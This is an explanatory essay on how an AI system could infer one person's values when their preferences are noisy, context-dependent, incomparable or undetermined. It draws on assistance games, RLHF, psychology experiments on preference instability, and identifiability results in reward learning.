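# How an AI system can learn one person's values when their preferences are unclear or depend on context

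## What value learning is, and the ways one person's preferences can be unclear

Value learning means inferring what a person wants from their choices, statements or other behaviour, so that an AI system can act on it. The alternative is to write the goal down in advance, which people do badly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example about a vacuum-cleaning robot. If its designers reward it for the act of cleaning up dirt, its best plan is to keep dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again indefinitely.

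Most value learning methods assume that the person has definite preferences for the system to find, but often the person does not. Someone may want different things on different days, be unable to say which of two options is better, or never have considered the matter. These difficulties are separate from disagreement between people, because they arise even with a single user.

### Preferences, utility functions and the learning loop

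Ana is an invented user whose AI assistant books her tables, keeps her calendar and drafts some of her mail. "Ana prefers quiet cafés to lively ones" can mean that she tends to choose the quiet ones, likes them more, or judges them better all things considered. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) distinguish these meanings in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. All three are usually true together, but if Ana keeps accepting invitations that she does not enjoy and thinks she ought to refuse, she prefers accepting only in the first sense.

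A *utility function* U gives each option a number, so that U(A) > U(B) exactly when Ana prefers A to B. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces the idea to Daniel Bernoulli, who in the eighteenth century used "utility" to mean the inner worth of an outcome rather than an amount of money. In the twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms, a utility function can represent those preferences, and the person acts as if to maximize expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. One axiom, transitivity, requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. Another, completeness, requires that for any two options the person either prefer one or regard them as equally good.

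Machine-learning researchers more often speak of a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each step in a course of action. The sum of these numbers is the utility of the whole course. Developers train a *reward model* to score options or outputs by how much a person is likely to prefer them.

The basic loop runs from data to inferred preferences to action. Ana closes the page of a crowded bar and asks for "somewhere I can read". Her assistant uses this to revise its *posterior*, the probabilities it gives to the different utility functions Ana might have after seeing the data. It then picks the action *a* with the highest value under those probabilities:

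value of *a* = Σ P(U | data) × U(*a*), summed over the possible utility functions U

Suppose the assistant is considering two utility functions for Ana, both on the same scale. The first has probability 0.7 and assigns 10 to a quiet café and 4 to a lively one. The second has probability 0.3 and assigns 2 to the quiet café and 9 to the lively one. The quiet café's expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, and the lively one's is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.5, so the assistant books the quiet one. It then uses Ana's reaction as new data.

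### Where the idea came from

Researchers were inferring preferences from behaviour before the phrase "value learning" came into use. In reinforcement learning, a system learns how to behave from rewards, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards from behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented three algorithms that assume observed behaviour is optimal and recover a reward function that it would maximise. Ng and Russell knew that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so they used a rule of thumb to choose among them, favouring the function that most sharply separated the observed behaviour from worse alternatives.

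*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) proposes that a system act on the preferences it infers. Dewey's "value learners" maximise a utility function that they do not know at the start, provided that someone tells them what counts as evidence about it. The weighted sum above is in essence Dewey's rule. The LessWrong wiki quotes the proposal as giving an agent "a pool of possible utility functions", with probabilities that depend on the agent's history of interactions. *What is ambitious value learning?* (Shah, 2018) uses the term "ambitious value learning" for the strongest form of this plan, which is to learn an explicit utility function that captures what people care about and then have an AI system maximise it. The aim is for the system to maximise that function better than people could, whereas a system that only imitates people can at best match them.

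Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recast the problem as a two-player game, now usually called an *assistance game*. The human knows the reward function and the robot does not, but both receive the same reward from it. A robot that watches someone make coffee in the morning should therefore learn that the person wants coffee, without wanting coffee itself. Since both players gain from what the robot learns, the human has a reason to teach it.

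Their paperclip example shows how. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that started with every value of θ equally likely, and assumed the person was choosing as they would alone, would learn only that θ is above 0.5. Its average estimate would be 0.75, and it would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to the person. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.04 in the demonstration and gains 3.2 afterwards.

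Russell takes uncertainty about the objective as the starting point for AI in general, and counts commands, requests and even inaction as evidence of what people want. For years, researchers tried assistance games only on toy problems with around ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled them up to house-building in the video game Minecraft, where the assistant must work out which of more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible structures its partner has in mind. The assistant cut a simulated partner's building actions from 200 to 158, while the completed share of the house rose from about 71% to 80%. Real players also needed fewer actions with its help. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the person's preference change from one round to the next, while the assistant sees only what the person does.

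### How today's assistants learn

Commercial assistants mostly learn by a cruder method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Before release, annotators compare pairs of outputs for the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers fit a reward model to these marks and then tune the assistant to produce outputs that score well. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, objects that the result fits an "average user" who may not exist. Whether or not such a user exists, the scores are weak evidence about Ana because they are based on the pooled judgments of strangers.

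Information about the individual comes in later, largely through memory. Since April 2024, ChatGPT has been able to save notes when a user asks it to, and since April 2025 a background process has also drawn material from past chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced a new version in June 2026, describes a user planning a trip to Singapore who prefers "a quiet dinner over a crowded bar". The assistant learns this preference from earlier travel planning and chooses restaurants to match. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* gives the company's own figures for how well the system follows preferences, which rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. OpenAI's example of this kind of test is whether a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian ones, and that question has a known right answer.

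Memory of this kind involves interpretation. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) describes a system with memory of a user as "designed to read selected notes". According to *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026), such notes record more of what a system inferred the user meant than of what the user said. If Ana's file reads "prefers quiet places", the system has already interpreted how broadly her remark applies.

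### Unclear preferences and merely unknown ones

Two cafés near Ana's office serve the same coffee at the same price. She goes to one on Monday, the other on Tuesday and back to the first on Wednesday, and nothing about the days explains the switches. This is *noise*, random variation in her choices that doesn't reflect what she wants. Models of choice commonly account for noise by assuming that a person picks the better option more often than the worse one, but not always, and that most inconsistent choices are between options that are nearly equal. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) represents noise by describing a person as a utility function together with independent random terms. Noise can also obscure a strong preference, as when Ana taps the wrong button.

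Ana's choice between quiet and lively places depends on the day. On workdays she wants a table where she can read, and at weekends she wants company. *Context* means the circumstances of a choice, such as time, mood, company, the wording of a question or the other options on offer. If the assistant's notes list the places Ana chose but not the days, the day becomes *hidden context*, and her regular pattern looks like indecision. Gârbacea gives an example closer to everyday chatbot use, in which the same user may want one kind of answer when casually exploring a topic and another when making a critical decision. Context can also change slowly. Russell asks whether a machine should serve the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two.

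Ana also has two job offers, one for a secure post near her parents and the other for riskier work abroad that she would love. She prefers neither, but she does not consider them equally good, since a slightly higher salary at one would not make her prefer it. The offers are *incomparable* for her, so her preferences are *incomplete*. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a "preferential gap". Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Ana will eventually have to accept one of the offers, and her acceptance will look like any other choice in the assistant's data.

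Ana has never considered whether her assistant should keep answering friends in her style if she became too ill to write. She has no view, and there may be no fact about her that determines one. Her past behaviour, and even a full record of her brain, may support several answers equally well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a preference need not exist before someone asks about it. A commenter on Shah's post similarly argues that a person's aims in life may depend on which of two convincing moral arguments they hear. The same discussion includes the opposing view that there is, in principle, a best way to decide even these cases.

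All of this is *ambiguity*, which here means that the question of what the person wants has no single clear answer. (Decision theorists use the word for unknown probabilities.) A preference isn't ambiguous just because the learner doesn't know it. For example, Ana always wants an aisle seat and would say so at once, but her assistant has never booked her a flight. The basic assistance game has this structure, because the person knows θ, or knows which house to build, and the machine does not. Ana may not know the answer either. She has never eaten oysters, but if she would dislike them at the first bite, an answer exists even though nobody knows it yet. Russell mentions versions of the game for people who do not know their own preferences.

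Suppose a friend is arranging a surprise for Ana and asks the assistant which option she wants. A truthful answer would be different in each case.

| Case | Ana's options | A truthful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Two near-identical cafés | Either; any difference is tiny |
| Context | A quiet place or a lively one | It depends on the day |
| Incomparable options | Two job offers | Neither, and they are not equally good |
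| No unique fact | Whether the assistant should write in her style during an illness | More than one answer fits her |
| Ignorance | Aisle seat or window seat | One of them, but the assistant does not know which |

A posterior over utility functions suits the last row well, because the assistant can believe that Ana probably wants the aisle and become more certain as it learns more. It is much less clear that such a posterior suits the job offers. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the usual way of aligning a system with one person assumes that the person's preferences are fixed, complete and independent of context. A designer could keep that assumption and treat each of Ana's cases as having one right answer that her assistant has yet to find. Or the designer could build a learner that can represent the lack of a single right answer, including "it depends", "neither", and several answers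 at once. The central question is which approach a value learner should take.

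## How much one person's answers vary

Suppose Ana's assistant asks her the same question on two days and gets two different answers. She may have made a mistake or changed her mind. The circumstances may have differed in a way that mattered to her, or she may not have had a ranking of the options on either day. Psychologists, economists and AI researchers have run experiments that lead people to answer inconsistently, and each design can distinguish between some of these explanations but not others.

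### Asking the same question again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the second of their two studies, the patients differed in years of life they would gain, time spent waiting, number of elderly dependents, weight, and hours they could work after the transplant. Each session contained 60 pairs, and participants could take part in ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session. To make these repeats harder to recognise, the researchers swapped the patients' sides of the screen and shuffled the order of the features. They recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, and analysed the answers of the 19 and 52, respectively, who gave at least half of the 600 requested.

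People in the second study made their usual choice more than 99% of the time when one patient had a clear advantage, but 86% to 88% of the time on the three contested pairs. Some people chose each patient half the time on a contested pair, and only five of the 52 never changed their answer on any of the six pairs. Across both studies, Boerstler and colleagues report that people changed their answers on contested cases about 10% to 18% of the time.

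This way of scoring makes people look more consistent than a simple retest would. The lowest possible score is 50%, and someone who answered 20 times by flipping a coin would score about 59% on average. If someone departs from their usual choice 14% of the time, two of their answers picked at random will differ 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86).

Carelessness explains little of the variation. People took longer when they went against their usual choice. For one of the contested pairs, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual choice. In the second study, a pop-up window let participants take back a choice before it counted, and they did so in fewer than 2% of trials. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the variation either, because one of the easy pairs differed on all five features, just as the contested pairs did. The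 most important factor was how closely matched the two patients were by the person's own priorities. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and used the weights to score both patients. The smaller the gap between the two scores, the less stable the person's choice (the correlation between gap and stability was 0.43).

One would expect that pattern if people have a utility function and make random errors near ties, but also if they cannot rank some patients at all. The fitted model gives every patient a number, so if a person wavers between two patients because they cannot compare them, those patients will tend to get similar numbers. Repeating the same question rules out differences in what the person was asked, but it does not distinguish a near tie from an inability to compare the patients.

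Asking someone the same question repeatedly can reveal a change of mind if there are enough repeats. Someone who picks one patient in the first five sessions and the other in the last five has probably changed their view, while someone who alternates probably has not. Both score 50% for stability, so a researcher has to look at the order of the answers to tell them apart, and two sessions are too few for that.

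Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions over every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models of the same person on different days agreed on about 80% of pairs, and models of different people on about 73%. The roughly 20% disagreement between days overstates how much people changed. When the researchers simulated a chooser who always applied the same rule, models fitted to different sessions still agreed on only about 89% of pairs. More than half of that disagreement could therefore come from fitting each model to only 60 answers.

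People who judge AI outputs contradict themselves at a similar rate. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two chatbot responses to one of their own past queries, one that drew on personal memories and one that didn't. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 cases, or 68%. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The second figure comes from 29 comparisons, too few to distinguish it from chance. The researchers then kept only the "much better" pairs for their reward model, which made the data cleaner but also removed the cases where a person's preference was least clear.

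Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, had 16 people label 200 short texts and label them again two weeks later. The tasks included deciding whether a message was offensive and whether one sentence followed from another. People repeated their own label 74.2% of the time. The researchers picked texts because earlier annotators had disagreed on them, so the rate for ordinary texts is probably higher. Individual rates ranged only from 67.5% to 81.5%, so the inconsistency did not come from a few careless people.

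Designers often treat this kind of inconsistency as a flaw in the data. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether robots can act on personal preferences without waiting for instructions. The benchmark repeats 20 of its 1,800 scenarios for each participant and gives less weight to people whose answers are less stable. This weighting makes sense if the changes are mistakes, but it also reduces the influence of people who, like Ana with her cafés, want different things on different days.

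### Changing how the question is put

A second kind of experiment changes something that should make no difference, such as the wording. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases of this in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful various requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. They found 281 cases in which one annotator had rated two requests with the same meaning. In 16.7% of these, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. The wording may have caused the difference, but no annotator in PluriHarms rated an identical request twice, so nobody knows how much the ratings would have differed with the wording unchanged.

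Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic avoided this problem in 1971 by predicting which way people would contradict themselves. They offered students pairs of bets with nearly the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students chose between the bets and, separately, put a price on each. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Most never did the opposite, which was to choose the long shot but price the safe bet higher.

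Simple noise would not produce reversals that run so strongly in one direction. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the odds. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding by using real money and controlling for several alternative explanations, but the reversals persisted. The design therefore isolates an effect of context, here the form of the question, but it does not show which answer, if either, is the person's real preference.

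A person's choice between two options can also depend on what else is offered. Suppose Ana is choosing between a restaurant with excellent food 20 minutes away and a plainer one 5 minutes away. Her assistant adds a third, with good food 30 minutes away. The third is worse than the first on both counts, but it may make the first look better. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported this *decoy effect* in 1982. If people had fixed utility functions, plus noise that did not depend on which options were offered, adding an option could never make an existing one more popular.

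The decoy effect has replicated less reliably than preference reversals. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found it mainly when experimenters described the options with numbers, and rarely when people saw or tasted them. The same year Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported that only 11 of 91 attempts to produce the effect gave reliable results. Decoy experiments also commonly show the two menus to different groups. A higher share for the first restaurant then shows that the decoy would change some people's choices, but it doesn't identify those people. An AI system learning one user's values needs to know whether the decoy would change that user's choices.

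Such results led Slovic and other psychologists to think that people often *construct* preferences when asked for them, a view Zhi-Xuan and colleagues share. On this view, the form of a question affects the answer because different forms bring different considerations to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues apply the idea to feedback on AI and distinguish constructed preferences from *non-attitudes*, which are answers people give when they have no opinion. The idea of non-attitudes goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers on some political issues bore little relation to their earlier answers.

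In PRISM, another dataset of ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem balanced or evasive. Both examples come from 44 repeated ratings that the researchers selected because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so they don't show how common such swings are. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They based this partly on whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the content, which helps explain why every inconsistent rating of a greeting counted as a non-attitude.

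In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when their choices are swapped. Fifty participants picked the better of two AI responses and then explained their choice on a new page. Four times per person, that page presented the rejected response as their pick. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star and then, after a swap, praised the rejected answer for its accuracy, although it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The page did not show the two responses side by side, so some participants may have forgotten which one they had picked. The experiment shows that a person's explanation is weak evidence of why they chose something, but not that they would choose differently if asked again.

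Someone who works out an answer afresh each time can still reach the same one, so constructed answers need not be arbitrary. People may have had no ready-made opinion about the fictional kidney patients, yet on the easy pairs they reached the same verdict more than 99% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that constructed answers can be consistent, and they place answers on a scale from no preference to a firm one. Signs of a firm preference include that it stays stable over time, doesn't change with the wording of the question and predicts what the person does.

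### When people would rather not choose

In the experiments so far, people did not notice their inconsistency or would perhaps have wanted to correct it. To test whether people also vary their answers knowingly, Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, repeated some questions far apart, as earlier experimenters had, and others several times in a row, after telling participants that the questions would repeat. Their overview article, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022), reports that 71% of participants still gave different answers to questions repeated in a row, almost only on "hard" questions, where neither option was clearly better. People who varied their answers to these questions also tended to vary them when the repetitions were far apart.

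In the 2015 working paper, Agranov and Ortoleva tried to distinguish three explanations for why answers vary: random changes in taste, mistakes, and deliberate randomisation. A taste that depends on mood is unlikely to change between a question and its immediate repeat. Mistakes are also a poor explanation when people know the question is the same and could copy their last answer. That leaves deliberate randomisation, but the motive for it is unclear. People may be hedging, trying to avoid regret, or unable to rank the options, and someone who finds the options equally good loses nothing by alternating. *Deliberately Stochastic* describes related evidence from Dwenger and colleagues, who found that many people choose a lottery between the available options when they could take one directly.

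For *Indecision Modeling* (2021), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues showed two groups the same 15 pairs of kidney patients. The 60 people in the first group had to pick one patient from each pair. The 62 in the second could choose to flip a coin instead, and did so in 275 of their 930 answers, or about 30%. If people want a coin flip only when the patients are about equally good, then counting each flip as half a vote for each patient should reproduce the first group's result. Counted that way, the less popular patient would get 22.7% of the vote, but the first group gave that patient 16.6%. Discarding the coin flips gives 11.3%, which is too low.

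If the two groups were otherwise alike, these figures imply that people who would rather have flipped a coin picked the more popular patient about 70% of the time when they had to choose. They leaned toward one patient but didn't want that to decide who got the kidney. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. When forced to choose, participants overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. A learner that sees only forced choices would infer that one extra drink a week should decide who gets a kidney.

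The first study compared different people, so it can't show why any one person was indecisive. In a second study, 132 people each judged 40 pairs with the coin available. The researchers set aside the 26 who never used it. For each of the other 106, they fitted several models to half of that person's answers. Five of the models represent different reasons for indecision.

| When the person wants to flip a coin | People this model fitted best |
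|---|---|
| The patients are close in value | 29 |
| Both patients have high value | 22 |
| The patients are far apart in value | 11 |
| Both patients have low value | 8 |
| Neither patient is better on every feature | 0 |

A neural network best fitted another 30 people, and two simple baseline models best fitted the remaining six. The exact counts are uncertain because there were only 20 answers to fit for each person, but no single reason for indecision explains everyone's answers. The zero in the last row counts against one strict version of incomparability, in which people refuse to rank two patients whenever each has some advantage. People may still find patients incomparable when the advantages on both sides are large. People may also choose a coin flip to avoid responsibility for a life-and-death choice, and the study can't distinguish this motive from having no ranking.

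Other experiments let people delay the decision. In 1992 Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked students to imagine a one-day sale. When the shop offered one popular CD player at a bargain price, 34% said they would wait, compared with 46% when it also offered a better, more expensive model at a bargain price. For someone with a complete ranking, another good option should never make waiting more attractive. People seem to have waited because the players were hard to compare, though some may have wanted time to find out more about them.

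Economists have since repeated the idea with real goods. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, Deferral, and Consistency*, forced some participants to choose and let others pay a small cost to defer. Participants who could defer generally made more consistent choices than those who could not. This suggests that some of the inconsistency in forced choices comes from questions that people would have preferred not to answer. Comparing the two groups cannot show which of one person's forced answers were to such questions.

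### Why split votes among annotators are a different matter

Datasets for training AI systems rarely include the same person judging the same pair of responses twice. Typically, several annotators judge each pair once, and they often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two such datasets and found that annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other, not counting cases where the preference was only slight. It traced most of the disagreement to factors such as length, format and unclear requests rather than to mistakes.

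Those percentages do not measure how often one annotator would change their mind. If ten people split six to four, perhaps six always prefer the first response and four always prefer the second, or perhaps all ten are unsure and each picks the first response 60% of the time. With only one vote per person, the two cases look the same. The kidney data contain an example close to the first case. On one contested pair, participants' pooled answers split 53% to 47%, yet individuals made their own usual choice 86% of the time on average. A model trained on the pooled answers would treat the question as a toss-up, even though most participants clearly favored one answer.

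Asking each annotator how sure they are does not fully solve the problem. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) let annotators choose several labels for how one sentence relates to another, but they chose just one in 83% of responses. It concluded that much of the variation is between people rather than within them. But a person can give one clear answer today and a different one in two weeks. On the same kind of task, using texts chosen to be contentious, Abercrombie and colleagues found that people repeated their own label only 72.6% of the time.

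Abercrombie and colleagues propose measuring how often annotators agree with each other and how often they agree with themselves. If annotators disagree with each other but each stays consistent, they probably have different views. If they also disagree with themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult. However, two researchers who independently sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones often disagreed, and their categories did not predict either kind of agreement. Repeated questions can separate variation within a person from variation between people, but they do not explain it on their own. Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 papers, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics, that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves.

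## Why behaviour alone does not settle what a person wants

Suppose Ana's assistant has watched her in every situation she could face, as often as it likes, and can predict her choices perfectly, including how often she wavers. To do more than copy her, it still has to work out what she wants, and many utility functions fit everything it has seen. Some differ in ways that don't change how it would help her, but others would lead it to do the opposite of what she wants.

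### Harmless differences and less harmless ones

If a quiet café scores 10 for Ana and a lively one 4, adding 100 to both scores or doubling them changes nothing she would do. The assistant couldn't use her choices to distinguish between these functions, and it doesn't need to, because they all lead to the same actions. The scale matters only when the assistant averages over several candidate functions. In the earlier calculation, the quiet café averaged 7.6 and the lively one 5.5. If the assistant multiplied the second candidate's scores by five, that candidate's ranking of the cafés would stay the same, but the lively café would now have the higher average, 16.3 to 10.

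Rewards that arrive step by step leave more open. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what different types of data leave undetermined even when the supply is unlimited. One undetectable change is a bonus that cancels itself. Suppose Ana's walk to the café crosses a park, and the learner adds 3 to the reward for entering the park and subtracts 3 for leaving it. Every route keeps the same total. The general form, *potential shaping*, replaces the reward R with

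R + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where Φ attaches any number to each state and γ is the discount on later rewards. Like rescaling, it never changes which behaviour is best.

A different change to the function does harm later. Ana often orders the dish of the day, which is soup half the time and curry half the time. She likes them equally, at 6 points each. A function that gives soup 12 and curry 0 gives the order the same average value, so it predicts the same orders. Then the kitchen starts serving curry nine days in ten. The order is still worth 6 to Ana, but the wrong function now values it at 1.2, and an assistant using that function would stop ordering it. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an action's results have different odds in a new setting, a reward function learned from behaviour in the old setting can assign that action any value. The proof assumes that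 rewards depend on an action's result, as they do here.

Asking Ana to compare a soup lunch with a curry lunch would expose the error, so the type of data matters as well as the amount. So does the way she makes mistakes. Many methods assume *Boltzmann* noise, in which the probability of choosing A over B is

e<sup>βU(A)</sup> / (e<sup>βU(A)</sup> + e<sup>βU(B)</sup>)

and a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β at 1, someone who prefers A by one point chooses it 73% of the time, and someone who prefers it by two points 88%. The frequency of mistakes therefore shows how strong a preference is, which error-free choices between A and B never do.

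| Unlimited data of this type | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal behaviour | Any rewards that make the same actions best |
| Behaviour with Boltzmann noise | Self-cancelling bonuses, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible results |
| Error-free comparisons of whole courses of action | At least the scale, self-cancelling bonuses and rewards in situations that never arise |
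| The same comparisons with Boltzmann noise | Self-cancelling bonuses and rewards in situations that never arise |

Combining types of data can narrow the range of preferences that would explain a person's behaviour, but most types leave similar gaps when the environment stays the same. Watching the person in several environments helps more.

The extra information in noisy choices is reliable only if the assumption about the noise is correct. Ana chooses quiet cafés on the five weekdays and lively ones on the weekend. A learner that doesn't know which day each choice was made, and assumes Boltzmann noise with β at 1, will infer that she prefers quiet cafés by about 0.9 points every day and that her weekend choices are mistakes.

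### The planner and the reward

These results all assume that the learner knows how a person's wants turn into choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which covers everything that leads from wants to behaviour, including skill, habit and bias. The person's *policy* π is what they would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit the person if p(R) = π. The learner sees only π and has to recover both p and R.

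Ana says yes when a colleague invites her for drinks in person, but declines when the same invitation comes by message. If these two facts fully described her behaviour, all of the following explanations would fit it.

| Reading | What Ana wants | How she chooses | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | To go if asked in person, to stay in if asked by message | Takes what she wants most | Exactly what she does now |
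| Anti-rational | The reverse | Takes what she wants least | The opposite of what she does now |
| Empty | Nothing; every outcome scores zero | Follows the rule "yes in person, no by message" | Anything |
| Awkward | An evening in (5) over an evening out (2) | Takes the better option, but can't refuse someone face to face | Always staying in |
| Awkward, reversed | An evening out (−2) over an evening in (−5) | Takes the worse option, but can't refuse someone face to face | Always going |

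All five readings predict the same two answers, so further observation cannot show which is right, though Ana's friends would probably choose the awkward one. Together, the readings support every possible way of handling the two invitations. The same problem arises for any person and any policy, because for every reward function there is a planner that produces the observed behaviour, even if it is only one that ignores the reward and outputs the behaviour directly. The system also has no safe course of action. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about *regret*, the value a system loses by not acting in the best way. Whatever the system does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible.

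Any planner p and reward function R have a reversed reading. The planner −p treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. The two minus signs cancel, so −p acting on −R gives the same behaviour as p acting on R. Every sensible account of a person therefore has a counterpart that fits their behaviour equally well but implies that they want the opposite.

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually favour the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. If a program describes a pair that fits the person's behaviour, it can also produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward. A few more instructions turn the policy into the empty reading (attach a reward of zero), the rational one (reward whatever the policy does) or the anti-rational one (add two minus signs).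 These three are therefore always within a few instructions of the simplest account. The argument holds only for a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one that abbreviates the sensible account to a single symbol.

They argue that the sensible account is much longer, because it has to record which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to specify such effects for every good. It would also have to define what counts as a mistake, which people disagree about. When Slovic and Tversky asked about a famous puzzle about gambles in 1974, participants gave different answers about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds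 after hearing an argument.

This last step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann label it a conjecture. The shortest way to generate complicated behaviour may be a complicated account. If Ana makes her choices because she likes evenings in and dreads refusing people, the shortest program for her behaviour might contain those two parts, and the three artificial readings would then be slightly longer. That would not rule out the mirror image, which is about as short as the original and could be shorter. An assistant that gave the awkward reading a 60% chance and its mirror image 40% would still act well, because its weighted sum would be 0.2 times the correct scores. If the percentages were swapped, it would always aim for the worst outcome.

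### What the learner can assume

People often work out what others want, even though they too see only behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions, and a learner needs some too. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* gives "regret is bad" as an example. If Ana regrets the drinks afterwards, a learner with this assumption has a reason to reject the reading in which she acted rationally.

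Listening to Ana doesn't settle what she wants, because speech is also behaviour, as Armstrong (2020) points out in *Learning human preferences*. Suppose she says, "I wish I'd said no." On the awkward reading she is reporting what she wants, but on the rational reading she may be saying it to seem hard-working. One of the simplest explanations of everything a person says and does is that they always act rationally and choose their words for their effect on listeners, whether or not they are true. Adding what other people have said and written doesn't rule this out. A learner can treat Ana's words as evidence only if it assumes something about when people tell the truth about themselves.

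Armstrong describes a hopeful case in which a few labelled examples, such as "this is a bias" and "people are at least weakly rational", are enough for a learner to start using psychology papers and novels as information about people. Large language models learn from much of this writing, so they begin with something like human habits of interpretation. Those habits may give an assistant good first guesses about Ana, but they are assumptions drawn from other people.

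A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests that comparing what people do with what they approve of might reveal biases. For instance, people are more impatient in their actions than in their stated views. But this gap alone doesn't show which side is biased, and neither did the preference reversals.

Another way to learn what a person wants is to look at how they reach their decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who stays in a hand against Bob. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. She acts the same way in both cases, even though the two rewards are exact opposites. Someone who could read her mental program could tell whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, but only if they knew which parts of the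 program represented each.

### Building in particular mistakes

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) specifies in advance which mistakes a person might make. Its model allows for false beliefs and for *time inconsistency*, the tendency to make plans and later abandon them. The model multiplies the value of an outcome *d* steps away by 1/(1 + *kd*), where *k* measures impatience. If *k* is 1 and each step is a day, a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When day 30 arrives, they switch and take the $100. The model distinguishes *naive* people, who don't foresee such switches, from *sophisticated* people, who plan around them. It uses a person's movements to calculate a joint posterior over their utilities, beliefs, impatience, type and noise level.

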